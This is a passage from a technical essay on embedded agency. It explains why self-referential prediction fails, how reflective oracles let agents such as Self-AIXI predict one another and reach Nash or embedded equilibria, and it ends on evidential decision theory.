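The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use. To limit what each trader can lose, it checks every assignment of true and false that the known theorems allow, and 100 unsettled sentences can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, such assignments.

The logical induction criterion does not guarantee that the good properties appear at any useful rate. If someone replaced all the prices for the first trillion days with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days. The criterion therefore gives no assurance about what an agent believes on the day it has to act.

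A logical inductor also doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about. And it lacks a property that many logicians wanted, which is that an agent's belief in a general law should approach certainty as it checks more and more instances of the law. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method can have this property and also approach fully consistent beliefs. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

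### Which method for which failure

| What the agent lacks | Suitable method | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A true model, though it knows some good strategies | Expert advice | A world that does not react to its actions, or reacts with a short memory |
| A complete model, though it can describe part of the world | Infra-Bayesianism | A set that contains the truth and is narrow enough to be useful |
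| Time to work out what its model implies | Logical induction | Far more computation than any real agent has |

The firm that kept switching between two prices could use either of the first two methods, because its customers don't react to past prices. If its experts were "always charge 2" and "always charge 10", it would approach the 68 per period that the low price earns. It would do as well with a partial hypothesis that the low price earns 68 on average and that leaves revenue at the high price unspecified. Similarly, an agent that believed only that a coin's bias is between 0.3 and 0.7 would refuse to pay 65 cents for the ticket on heads, because in the worst case the ticket is worth 30 cents.

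None of these methods helps the agent that kept to a routine because it feared a harsh world. With expert advice, the agent would still have to depart from the routine to learn what happens, and a single departure may be irreversible. If it planned for the worst case over both worlds, it would keep to the routine even more firmly. It could use a logical inductor to find out whether the world is harsh only if the answer followed from what it already knew.

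Real agents often have both an incomplete model and too little time, but most of the theorems deal with only one of these problems. Kosoy told Filan (2022) that infra-Bayesianism handles logical uncertainty to some extent, and does so better if the agent has a computer to experiment with. Such an agent could treat the results of programs it has not yet run as part of the world to learn about, and leave the results it cannot predict unspecified.

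## Predicting a world that reacts to the prediction

In the cases so far, agents' forecasts failed because their hypotheses were false or their calculations were unfinished. A forecast can also fail because somebody acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of a road still under construction, whose builders will look at the map and then choose a different route. Any map the mapmaker shows them will be wrong, even if she knows everything about the terrain, the budget and the builders.

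### The diagonal argument

A machine can do what the builders do without seeing the forecast, provided it can work the forecast out. Suppose a forecasting program takes a description of any machine and returns the colour of the lamp, red or green, that the machine will light. An opponent can defeat it in three steps:

1. He builds a machine that contains a copy of the forecasting program. By the trick that lets a program print its own text, the machine also contains a full description of itself.
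2. The machine runs the forecasting program on this description.
3. If the result is "red", the machine lights the green lamp. If the result is "green", it lights the red one.

Any answer the program gives about this machine is false. Adding a final step that reverses the answer doesn't help, because the machine's copy of the program would include that step too. The program can avoid an error only by never answering. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others.

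Forecasting in probabilities doesn't help either. The machine can light the green lamp whenever the program gives red a probability of at least 1/2, and the red lamp otherwise. The program then never assigns the actual outcome a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit per forecast, even though the machine is deterministic.

The argument assumes that the machine can run the program to the end before it has to act. It also builds each machine to defeat one particular program, so it shows that every forecaster fails in some world without showing that a single world defeats them all. A second program that contains a copy of the first, for example, could predict the first program's machine perfectly, and defeating this second program would require another machine.

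### Forecasts nobody can make and forecasts nobody can announce

The mapmaker cannot announce a true forecast to the people it concerns, but one may exist, and she could keep it secret. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some human choices are unpredictable in a stronger sense, in that the prediction cannot be made even in secret ("Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not").

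Scriven's subject cares more about surprising the predictor than about the difference between her best option and her worst. She also has all the predictor's information and can work out what it implies before she chooses. Suppose she is ordering dinner and the information implies that she will order the fish. She works this out and orders something else, which makes the implication false. The information must therefore imply either something false about her choice or nothing about it. This strategy is better for her than choosing at random, since a predictor guessing among four dishes would then be right a quarter of the time.

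In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that the argument has a hidden premise that the predictor and the diner can both finish their calculations. Suppose each has to simulate the other and therefore needs more steps than the other carries out. If the predictor can do 1,000 steps and the diner 2,000, she duplicates his prediction and violates it. If he can do 3,000, she runs out of time before she can work out his prediction and violate it. No pair of step limits lets both finish. Scriven could let the diner postpone her order indefinitely, but the predictor could then have unlimited time too, and neither would ever finish.

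Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some possible diner who defeats him, but they deny that any one diner defeats every predictor, which they think Scriven needs to show. Scriven thought the weaker claim was enough to call the unpredictability essential. He compared it with Gödel's theorem, which provides an unprovable formula for each system of a certain kind, not one formula that is unprovable in every system. The two sides disagree partly about the word "essential", but Lewis and Richardson are right that the argument doesn't show that any particular person is impossible to predict.

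In 1960 Donald MacKay asked what a person should make of a forecast of her own choice. He assumed only that a change in her beliefs involves a change in her brain. Suppose a scientist who knows everything about her brain calculates that she will leave home at 8:10. If she heard this forecast and believed it, her brain would no longer be in the state the scientist used in the calculation, and the forecast might fail. The scientist might find another forecast, 8:20, that would come true if she believed it. But if she didn't believe it, she would leave at 8:10. She would be right to believe the second forecast and equally right to disbelieve it, so it isn't a fact that she has to accept.

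MacKay's argument works for forecasts whose truth depends on whether the person being predicted believes them. Many forecasts about people don't depend on that, and the argument does not refute the forecast of 8:10 that the scientist keeps to himself.

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish a predictor embedded in the universe from an observer outside it. In a deterministic universe, today's state fixes what will happen tomorrow, but there might still be some event that no subsystem could predict. Takács goes further and argues that an omniscient predictor cannot exist "even in a Platonic sense". But the world can't react to a forecast that never enters it, so the paradox gives no reason to rule out an outside observer.

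### What a system cannot find out about itself

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predictor could fully predict its own future, even in a world of classical physics. According to Takács, he based this argument on Gödel's work. The question "Will your answer to this question be no?" shows the difficulty. A machine that answers yes is wrong because it didn't answer no, and one that answers no is wrong because it did. Popper's conclusion holds for a machine that has to answer every question about itself, but such a machine might still predict most of its own behaviour.

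Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, turned this into a general theorem. Let *u* be a complete history of the universe. A device has a setup *X*(*u*), which includes the question somebody puts to it, and a conclusion *Y*(*u*), which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. It can infer a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ might have, some setup *x* guarantees a correct answer to the question "is Γ equal to γ?":

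$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \big[\,Y(u) = 1 \iff \Gamma(u) = \gamma\,\big] \qquad \text{for every history } u$$

Now let Γ be the device's own conclusion and γ be −1. The device would need a setup in which it answers yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible. The same trick works for a question about the outside world. In a deterministic universe, some of tomorrow's possible states follow from the device answering yes today. If someone asks the device whether tomorrow's state will be outside that set, either answer is wrong.

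The theorem makes no assumption about the device's speed or storage, or about chaos or quantum mechanics. It holds even if somebody has loaded the correct answer into the device. It covers observing and remembering as well as predicting, because the definition of inference doesn't mention time, and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds control. But the definition is demanding, since a device that gets only one of the two questions about its own conclusion right still fails to infer it. Wolpert grants that such limits often don't matter, because we usually want a device to infer only certain things.

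His more informative theorem shows that two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. If they could, we could set up the first to answer whether the second will output yes, which would make their outputs equal, while setting up the second to answer whether the first will output no, which would make them opposite. Two independent predictors therefore cannot both predict each other infallibly, though the theorem allows one to predict the other. It does not apply to devices whose setups constrain each other.

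Being inside a system also limits what an observer can know about its present state. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains him, whether it is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. For a finite world, this follows from the counting argument about an agent's memory. Breuer's result holds whenever the system contains more than the observer, and it does not require an adversary. The observer may still be able to tell many states apart.

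### Forecasts that come true when published

A published forecast can still come true when the public reacts to it, because the forecaster can often allow for that reaction. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in 1954, and Herbert Simon showed it separately the same year, writing about election polls.

Suppose a newspaper forecasts the share of commuters who will take a certain bridge, and people who expect a crowd stay away. If the forecast is *f*, the actual share is 0.9 − 0.6*f*. A forecast of 0.9 reduces the share to 0.36, while a forecast of 0.36 raises it to 0.684. The forecast comes true if it equals its own result:

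$$f = 0.9 - 0.6f \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f = \frac{0.9}{1.6} = 0.5625$$

If the newspaper publishes every day, it can approach the right forecast without solving the equation. Each day it prints the previous day's share, and its error shrinks by 40%. This would not work if the share were 1 − *f*. The right forecast would then be 0.5, but a newspaper that started with 0.9 would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

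A self-consistent forecast always exists if the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and changes continuously with the forecast. The outcome cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react, which may be harder than predicting what they would do if she said nothing. Wolpert says that adaptive control theory, which engineers use to design controllers that adjust as they run, refutes an earlier claim that a prediction can never take account of the effect of learning it.

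There can also be more than one self-consistent forecast. If a bank's customers hear that nobody will withdraw their money, nobody does, and if they hear that everybody will, everybody does. Either forecast would come true, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one over the other, even though her choice decides whether the bank survives.

If the outcome flips at a threshold, every forecast can be wrong. Suppose every commuter takes the bridge when the forecast is below 0.5 and stays away otherwise. A forecast below 0.5 leads to a share of 1, and any other forecast leads to a share of 0. The machine with two lamps works the same way. Real crowds are usually easier to forecast because people have different thresholds. If each of 1,000 commuters switches at a different forecast, the share moves in steps of 0.001, so some forecast is always within 0.001 of the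 truth.

### Players who try to learn each other's strategies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Even wins a dollar if the sides match, and Odd wins a dollar if they differ. If Even thinks Odd is more likely to show heads, she shows heads, and if Odd thinks Even is more likely to show heads, he shows tails. If both play by fixed rules and both predict correctly, the sides must match and also differ, which is impossible.

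Game theory resolves this with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium of a single round has both players show heads with probability 1/2. The equilibrium specifies what the players should expect of each other, but not whether they could have learned to expect it.

#### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players can learn to play a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) set out these conditions in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The players repeat the same game forever, see each other's moves, know their own payoffs and always play a best reply to their beliefs. Those beliefs must also contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives a probability above zero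 to the strategies the others actually use.

This works because of the bound on a Bayesian predictor's loss. Even gives some probability to Odd's actual strategy, so in the long run her forecasts become almost as good as those of someone who knew it. Her best reply to her forecast is then almost a best reply to what Odd does, and the same holds for Odd. Their play therefore comes close to an equilibrium in which neither could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies. They don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume the other is rational.

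Kalai and Lehrer used the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. A player who is nearly certain that the other will first defect in round 10 may do best to start defecting in round 9, which is also a strategy of this kind. So the players' best replies stay within the set of strategies they consider, but the set is very small.

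#### Matching pennies without a grain of truth

Suppose Even and Odd each assume that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed, unknown bias, and each starts with a uniform prior over that bias. Each plays the best reply to the side the other has shown more often, and shows heads when the counts are equal. Even then shows heads 3 times, tails 7 times, heads 11 times and so on. Odd's first four runs last 1, 5, 9 and 13 rounds.

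The proportion of heads approaches one half for both players, as in the equilibrium, but neither has learned to predict the other. Each thinks the other's next move is close to a fair toss. Yet an onlooker who guessed that both would repeat their last moves would be wrong about each player only 70 times in the first 10,000 rounds. Neither player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, because no fixed bias produces long alternating runs of heads and tails.

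If we added Odd's actual rule to Even's hypotheses, she would learn to predict him and win, but his rule would no longer be a sensible reply to hers. If he also learned to predict her, he would change his behaviour, and his new rule might again be outside her hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant point out that for a single learner, realizability may be unrealistic but is usually at least consistent. Among players who reason about each other, the assumption may be inconsistent.

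#### Nachbar, and Foster and Young

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that this problem is general. As Wyeth and colleagues summarize his result, no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once in a repeated game like matching pennies:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
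- **Purity:** for every strategy that randomizes, the class contains one that doesn't, and that makes only moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

The diagonal argument shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose Even's strategy has no randomness and belongs to the class. By symmetry, the class also contains the strategy that works out Even's move and shows the other side. If Even could learn to predict every strategy in the class, she would learn to predict this one and match it, but it never matches her. Randomizing could let her avoid this contradiction, and the purity condition is there to prevent that. The result doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the better move in a single round whatever the other player does.

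Nachbar's theorem requires dropping one of its conditions, and Wyeth and colleagues choose to drop purity. They do this with reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Where a fixed answer would be contradictory, the oracle randomizes.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. Suppose each payoff in matching pennies changes by a tiny random amount, so that Even wins $1.003 when both coins show heads and $1 when both show tails. If she cares only about the current round, she has a reason to randomize only when she believes that Odd shows heads with probability exactly 1/2.003, or about 0.49925. At any other belief, one side is strictly better and she shows it for certain. If the changes come from a continuous range, the probability that her belief ever equals that exact number is zero. The same holds for Odd, so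 neither randomizes and at least one of them fails to predict the other.

This result depends on players maximizing their expected payoffs exactly. An exact best reply switches abruptly at a threshold, as it does for the commuters, who all stay away at 0.5. A player could instead shift gradually from one action to the other as her belief changes, randomizing only while the two actions' expected payoffs are within a cent of each other. She would lose less than a cent per round, and Foster and Young's argument would no longer apply to her.

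### What a forecaster or player can still do

Wolpert proved that for any single quantity, some device can infer it. The impossibility results therefore allow a forecaster to answer the questions we care about, as long as they aren't equivalent to questions about its own answer. A forecaster can also make less specific predictions. Scriven notes that if his subject has many options, we can be confident that she won't choose a particular one, although this tells us little.

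In a game, a player can do reasonably well without predicting her opponent. For example, Even could use expert advice, with "always heads" and "always tails" as her two experts. Over 10,000 rounds, at least one expert must match Odd's moves at least 5,000 times, and Even's expected regret is at most 59, so she can expect to win at least 4,941 rounds whatever Odd does. If Odd shows heads 60% of the time, she can expect to win at least 5,941. She doesn't need a grain of truth for either result. But she has to pick her expert at random in each round, and if Odd could predict those random picks, he could win every time.

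## Building a set of hypotheses that contains agents like oneself

Even and Odd could learn to predict each other if each gave some probability to the strategy the other actually uses. This condition is trivially met if each player considers only the other's equilibrium strategy, since both beliefs are then true and neither player has a reason to change. Wyeth and colleagues set this solution aside because it need not involve any learning. The hard problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players whose beliefs range over it.

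Adding strategies to a class can destroy this property. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give an example in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. They consider adding tit for tat to Kalai and Lehrer's small class for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. With it added, a player's best reply is no longer in the class.

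### Programs that run each other

The most direct way to predict a program is to run it. Suppose Even and Odd are programs with unlimited time and copies of each other's code. Even starts by running Odd's program, which starts by running Even's, and so on forever, so neither ever shows a coin. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who observed that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly but cannot "simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

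To study problems that no program can solve, computer scientists imagine an oracle, a device that answers one kind of question correctly. A halting oracle answers whether a given program ever stops. With one, Even could predict Odd as long as he was an ordinary program. But if Odd has a halting oracle too, Even's oracle doesn't cover him, because it covers only ordinary programs. She would need a stronger oracle that covers programs with halting oracles, and Odd would then need an even stronger one to predict her. Each player can predict only opponents with weaker oracles. AIXI has the same problem, since it can't be part of any world it considers.

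### An oracle that covers its own users

A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. These machines can also flip coins. Each question names a machine *M* and a fraction *p*, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. Fallenstein and colleagues impose two conditions, in which *M*ᴼ is the machine running with the oracle *O*, and an answer of 1 means yes:

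$$P(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p)=1) = 1$$

$$P(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p)=1) = 0$$

If *M* outputs 1 with probability exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random, with any probabilities. Its answers are independent, so a machine that repeats a question may get a different answer.

This freedom resolves the paradox of the machine with two lamps, which looks up a forecast of its own behaviour and does the opposite. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the oracle is allowed to give either answer. If the query uses 0.7 instead, the oracle has to answer yes 30% of the time. A forecaster who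 consults the oracle about the first machine has the correct probabilities, and still loses one bit per forecast only because the outcome is now random.

Some machines may never stop. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must then answer as if the probability of 1 were some number from 0.5 to 0.7. It can divide the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs in any way, as long as its answers about that machine are consistent.

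### Why such an oracle exists

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues in effect set up an infinite table. For every question, the table gives the probability that the oracle answers yes, and for every machine, it gives the probability that the machine outputs 1. One can then revise the table in two ways:

- For each question (*M*, *p*), compare the table's entry for *M* with *p*. If it is higher, the new probability of yes is 1. If it is lower, the new probability is 0. If the two are equal, any probability is allowed.
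- For each machine, look one step ahead. If the machine is about to flip a coin, its new entry is the average of the entries for the two states it might enter. If it is about to ask a question, the average is weighted by the table's probability of yes. If it stops, the entry is its output.

A table describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own permitted revisions. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists if the permitted revisions always form a convex set and have no gaps as the table changes. The rule for equal values ensures both conditions. A similar rule would help the forecaster whose commuters all switch at 0.5. If the commuters could split in any proportion when the forecast is exactly 0.5, that forecast could come true.

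The proof shows that an oracle exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Fallenstein and colleagues also give a construction for a finite list of questions, provided that the machines on the list ask only questions from the same list, and at most *B* each. For *n* questions, they build a game with *n*(2*B* + 1) players, each with two options, and any Nash equilibrium gives suitable answers. Ten questions about machines that each ask at most three would need 70 players.

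### Matching pennies with an oracle

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. It has a world program that returns a utility between 0 and 1 for each action. A second program, the comparison machine, runs the world program once with each action, getting utility *u*₁ from action 1 and *u*₀ from action 0. It then outputs 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2. Its overall probability of outputting 1 is more than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent queries the oracle on whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the oracle returns yes. An agent with more actions can compare them two at a time.

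In matching pennies, let heads be action 1, a win be worth 1 and a loss be worth 0. If Odd shows heads with probability *q*, heads is worth *q* to Even and tails is worth 1 − *q*. Her comparison machine therefore outputs 1 with probability (*q* − (1 − *q*) + 1)/2, which equals *q*. If Even shows heads with probability *r*, Odd's comparison machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*.

Suppose *q* is above 1/2. The oracle must then answer yes to Even, so she always shows heads and *r* is 1. Odd's comparison machine then never outputs 1, so the oracle answers no and he never shows heads, which contradicts the assumption. If *q* is below 1/2, Even always shows tails, so Odd always shows heads, again a contradiction. So *q* must be 1/2, and similarly *r* must be 1/2. Both players behave as if they were tossing fair coins, although each follows the oracle's answer about which action is better.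 They don't get into an endless loop, because Even's comparison machine runs Odd's program, which makes one oracle call and stops.

The method also works with the slightly altered payoffs that Foster and Young considered. The only probability for Odd's move that is consistent with the oracle's answers is the one that leaves Even indifferent. A learner's belief about Odd would otherwise have no particular reason to equal that probability.

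Fallenstein and colleagues proved that in any game between agents of this kind, an oracle satisfies its conditions on the agents' questions if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The world program doesn't need a list of players, because opponents are parts of the world that consult the oracle. But the program's designer still has to specify what would happen if the agent's output were different.

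Every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the choice of oracle decides which equilibrium the agents play. If two drivers have to agree on a side of the road, both drive on the left under one oracle and on the right under another. Under a third, each chooses a side at random, so they may collide.

### From one round to learning

Those agents play once, in a world whose program they already have, although that program may include uncertainty. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein studied agents that interact many times and have to learn. Their hypothesis class contains every environment that a machine with a reflective oracle can generate. A Bayesian average over these environments also belongs to the class, because the oracle fills in the probabilities left missing by machines that never halt. AIXI's average over computable worlds, by contrast, is not computable. A machine with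 the same oracle can also compute the best policy for any environment in the class, so the class contains worlds inhabited by agents who hold beliefs over the same class.

They also proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm builds it from partial oracles, which answer only the first few questions on a list and round their probabilities to a grid. For each partial oracle, the algorithm runs the machines for a limited number of steps and checks whether any answer is wrong. If none is, it adds another question, makes the grid finer and runs the machines for longer. If every way of extending the partial oracle fails this check, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each answer changes only finitely many times, so the answers converge to a reflective oracle, though nobody can tell when a particular answer is final.

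No program can use reflective oracles in general to decide whether programs halt. If one could, a machine could use it to calculate the probability that the limit-computable oracle answers yes to a question about the machine itself. The machine could then always do the opposite of the more likely answer, so randomizing the answer would not make the oracle consistent.

#### Thompson sampling

An agent can have the truth in its hypothesis class and still act badly, as the agent that kept to its routine did. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore use Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random and follows the best policy for it, then picks again after a period long enough to include nearly all the reward that matters to the agent. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, about 460 steps contain 99% of the total weight. The agent follows the policy for the whole period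 because some plans produce reward only after many steps.

An agent that uses Thompson sampling is also a machine with a reflective oracle, so it belongs to the class and other agents can assign it nonzero probability. If every agent uses Thompson sampling, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable environment, even if none of them knows the environment at the start.

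#### Known games

Kalai and Lehrer originally asked about Bayesian players who know the game and always play a best reply. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 authors, say the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove an answer to this question, and they supply one. Their class contains every computable strategy and the best replies of Bayesian players whose beliefs range over that same class. In an infinitely repeated known game, such players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. If Even and Odd were players of this kind, they would stop producing long, predictable runs of heads and tails, and each would eventually predict the other hardly better than it could predict a fair coin.

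Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising, because nothing requires a Bayesian player to randomize. As in the single round, the oracle supplies the randomness when two actions are equally good. Wyeth and colleagues also extend the 2016 result for unknown games to players whose sets of actions and percepts differ from each other's. All of these strategies are limit computable.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by assuming that it will choose the best action at every future step. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns to predict what it will actually do. It has one Bayesian average over environments, ξ, and another over policies it might be following, ζ. After the history *h*, it chooses

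$$a = \arg\max_{a'} Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h, a')$$

where *Q* is the total reward it expects if it takes action *a′* now and then behaves as ζ predicts. It needs to compare only its next actions, because ζ takes the place of the rest of the search.

Suppose the left door pays 1. The right door pays nothing at first but leads to a choice between 0 and 5. AIXI takes the right door because it assumes it will choose the 5. If Self-AIXI thinks it would choose the 5 only 10% of the time, the right door is worth 0.5 to it, and it goes left. But if it has often seen itself pick the better option, it may raise that probability to 60%. The right door is then worth 3, so it goes right, as an agent that plans two steps ahead would. As ζ learns to predict these better choices, the agent can act as if it were planning further and further ahead.

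Catt et al.'s proof that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI relied on unproven assumptions. One was that ζ gives some probability to the agent's own policy, which raises the grain-of-truth problem for the agent's model of itself. Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. both solved this problem with reflective oracles.

Catt and colleagues also assumed that the agent's predictions of its own behaviour aren't much worse after unusual actions than after typical ones. The example of the two doors shows how this can fail. If ζ keeps predicting that the agent would take the 0 behind the right door, the agent will never go there and find out that it would take the 5. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for some choices of the universal machine that defines its prior, Self-AIXI may never converge to the best policy given its own beliefs, even when the grain-of-truth condition holds. The same is true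 of agents that look any fixed number of steps ahead. This disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture that their assumption holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes.

One way to repair Self-AIXI is to have it look further ahead as time passes. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) suggests another, which is to have the agent take a random action with a small probability ε. It would then occasionally go through the right door and see itself choose the 5. The paper gives a proof that this version eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible reward, although the agent never stops taking random actions.

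### Beliefs about universes that include oneself

Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about its policy, which it updates only on its actions, separate from its beliefs about its environment, which it updates only on its percepts. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by using universes as their agents' hypotheses. A universe is a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, and the agents update on both. Joint AIXI's hypotheses have the same form, but none of them can describe Joint AIXI's own behaviour, which is too hard to compute. With a reflective oracle, the hypothesis class includes the universes that contain such agents.

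Under the grain-of-truth theorem, the hypothesis class contains any universe in which one or more of these agents interact with an environment that a machine with the oracle can generate. Each agent's predictions of its future percepts and actions then converge to the true probabilities. The agents don't have to simulate one another's reasoning about one another, because the oracle's answers already account for this.

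Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions only about a single Bayesian average over all the machines that can consult it within certain limits. This oracle does not reassign the probability that a machine never produces its next output. An agent can therefore treat that probability as the chance that its universe ends, along with the agent itself. Reflective oracles and the normalized version of joint AIXI leave out this possibility. But the reflective universal inductor requires every agent to have the same prior, and a machine can ask only a limited number of questions per output. These agents cannot plan exactly over an infinite future, so they plan further ahead and more precisely as time passes.

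#### Similar agents

Because each hypothesis covers the whole universe, what an agent does can be evidence about others. Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection by comparing a universe's prior weight *w*(λ) with the product of the separate weights of the agent's policy π and its environment ν:

$$S(\lambda) = \log \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Suppose an agent thinks it will cooperate with probability 0.5, and thinks the same of its opponent. If the two choices were independent, both would cooperate with probability 0.25. If the agent instead gives that outcome probability 0.4, the connection between the choices is log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits.

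Meulemans and colleagues prove that every Solomonoff prior contains such connections, and that some are arbitrarily strong. Two unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, but two copies of one program take only slightly more than 1,000. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore favours universes with similar agents. But the theorem doesn't imply that the agents one actually meets are similar. They also show that a strongly connected prior can make exactly the same predictions as an unconnected one.

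### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Imagine that an AI agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma and has proof that its opponent is an exact copy of it. The agent's rewards are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the twin does, the agent gets 1 more by defecting, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. An agent with beliefs about universes cooperates instead. In every universe where it cooperates, its twin does too, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If it isn't sure that its opponent is a copy, it expects to gain 1 by cooperating if the opponent is a copy and to lose 1 otherwise, so it cooperates if it considers a copy more than 50% likely.

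Meulemans and colleagues show how two agents might come to believe this. The agents play repeatedly, care only about the current round and start with the same prior. Suppose each considers it 10% likely that the other is a copy, and both defect at first. Suppose also that their prior gives 5% to policies that always defect against a defector, and that half of the rest would stop defecting after each round. The prior probability that a policy defects for four rounds is then about 0.109. This is also the probability that two copies both do so, whereas for two independent players it is 0.109 squared. After four rounds of defection, each agent therefore raises its probability that the other is a copy from 0.1 to 0.504, and both cooperate from the fifth round on. If the prior gave 20% to policies that always defect, the probability of a copy could never exceed 0.36 while they kept defecting, so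 they would defect forever.

An agent that keeps itself separate from its environment can reach the same result if it gives enough probability to the hypothesis that the environment copies its move. It then falsely believes that its cooperation *causes* the other agent to cooperate, but its observations never contradict this. The hypothesis that the other agent is a copy of it is easier to justify than the hypothesis that the environment copies its move, because universes with two identical agents have short descriptions.

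#### New equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium as one in which each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, when it treats its own actions as evidence about the others, and those beliefs match what actually happens. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share a rule for judging actions they don't take, such as "if I had defected, my twin would have too". A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which each agent assumes that the others' strategies would stay the same if it acted differently. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

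Their agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria in repeated games whose payoffs they know. If the agents also have the same prior, their play comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium.

In more general environments, where agents also have to learn their rewards, the concept is too permissive for us to infer much from it about how well they will do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies in any environment is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, two shops could give their goods away forever if each believed that raising its price would ruin it permanently, because neither would ever test this belief. The same is true of the corresponding subjective Nash equilibrium, so the problem isn't specific to agents that include themselves in their models.

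### What the oracle takes for granted

Wyeth and Hutter think the reflective version of AIXI is underappreciated, and there is a good case for this. Before reflective oracles, it was unclear whether a large group of possible agents could hold consistent beliefs about one another, and the impossibility theorems suggested that they couldn't. Reflective oracles make it possible to define a class that contains every computable strategy and the agents that reason about the class.

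But the agents get this consistency from a shared oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. Two drivers with different reflective oracles might still collide, since an oracle need only be right about machines that consult it. The theory doesn't explain how separately built agents would come to share an oracle.

None of these agents could run on a real computer. A limit-computable oracle can be approximated, but there is no general way to tell how good the approximation is at any given time. Even 20 questions, with 1,000 possible probabilities for each answer, give 10⁶⁰ combinations. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another. Such a network forecasts without simulating anyone, so it doesn't get stuck in a loop either. But the grain-of-truth theorem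 doesn't apply to it, and its forecasts may be wrong in situations its training data don't cover.

Demski objects that reflective oracles let an agent find out the exact probability of each action another agent might take. An agent that builds a more capable successor usually can't do this, so it has to decide whether to trust choices it can't work out in advance, a decision that agents sharing a reflective oracle never face.

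## Comparing actions when the agent can predict its own choice

An agent with a reflective oracle compares two actions by running its world program once with each. It can do this only because a designer wrote the program to take the action as an input. When an agent models the whole world from inside, its model has no such input. Its own future action is one more fact in that model, and the agent may work out that fact before it acts.

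### Dividing by zero

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by treating it as evidence. The agent assumes that it takes the action, updates on that assumption and calculates its expected utility. The probability of an outcome *B* given an action *A* is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)}$$

If the agent is certain that it won't take *A*, this is 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent can't compare *A* with its other actions.

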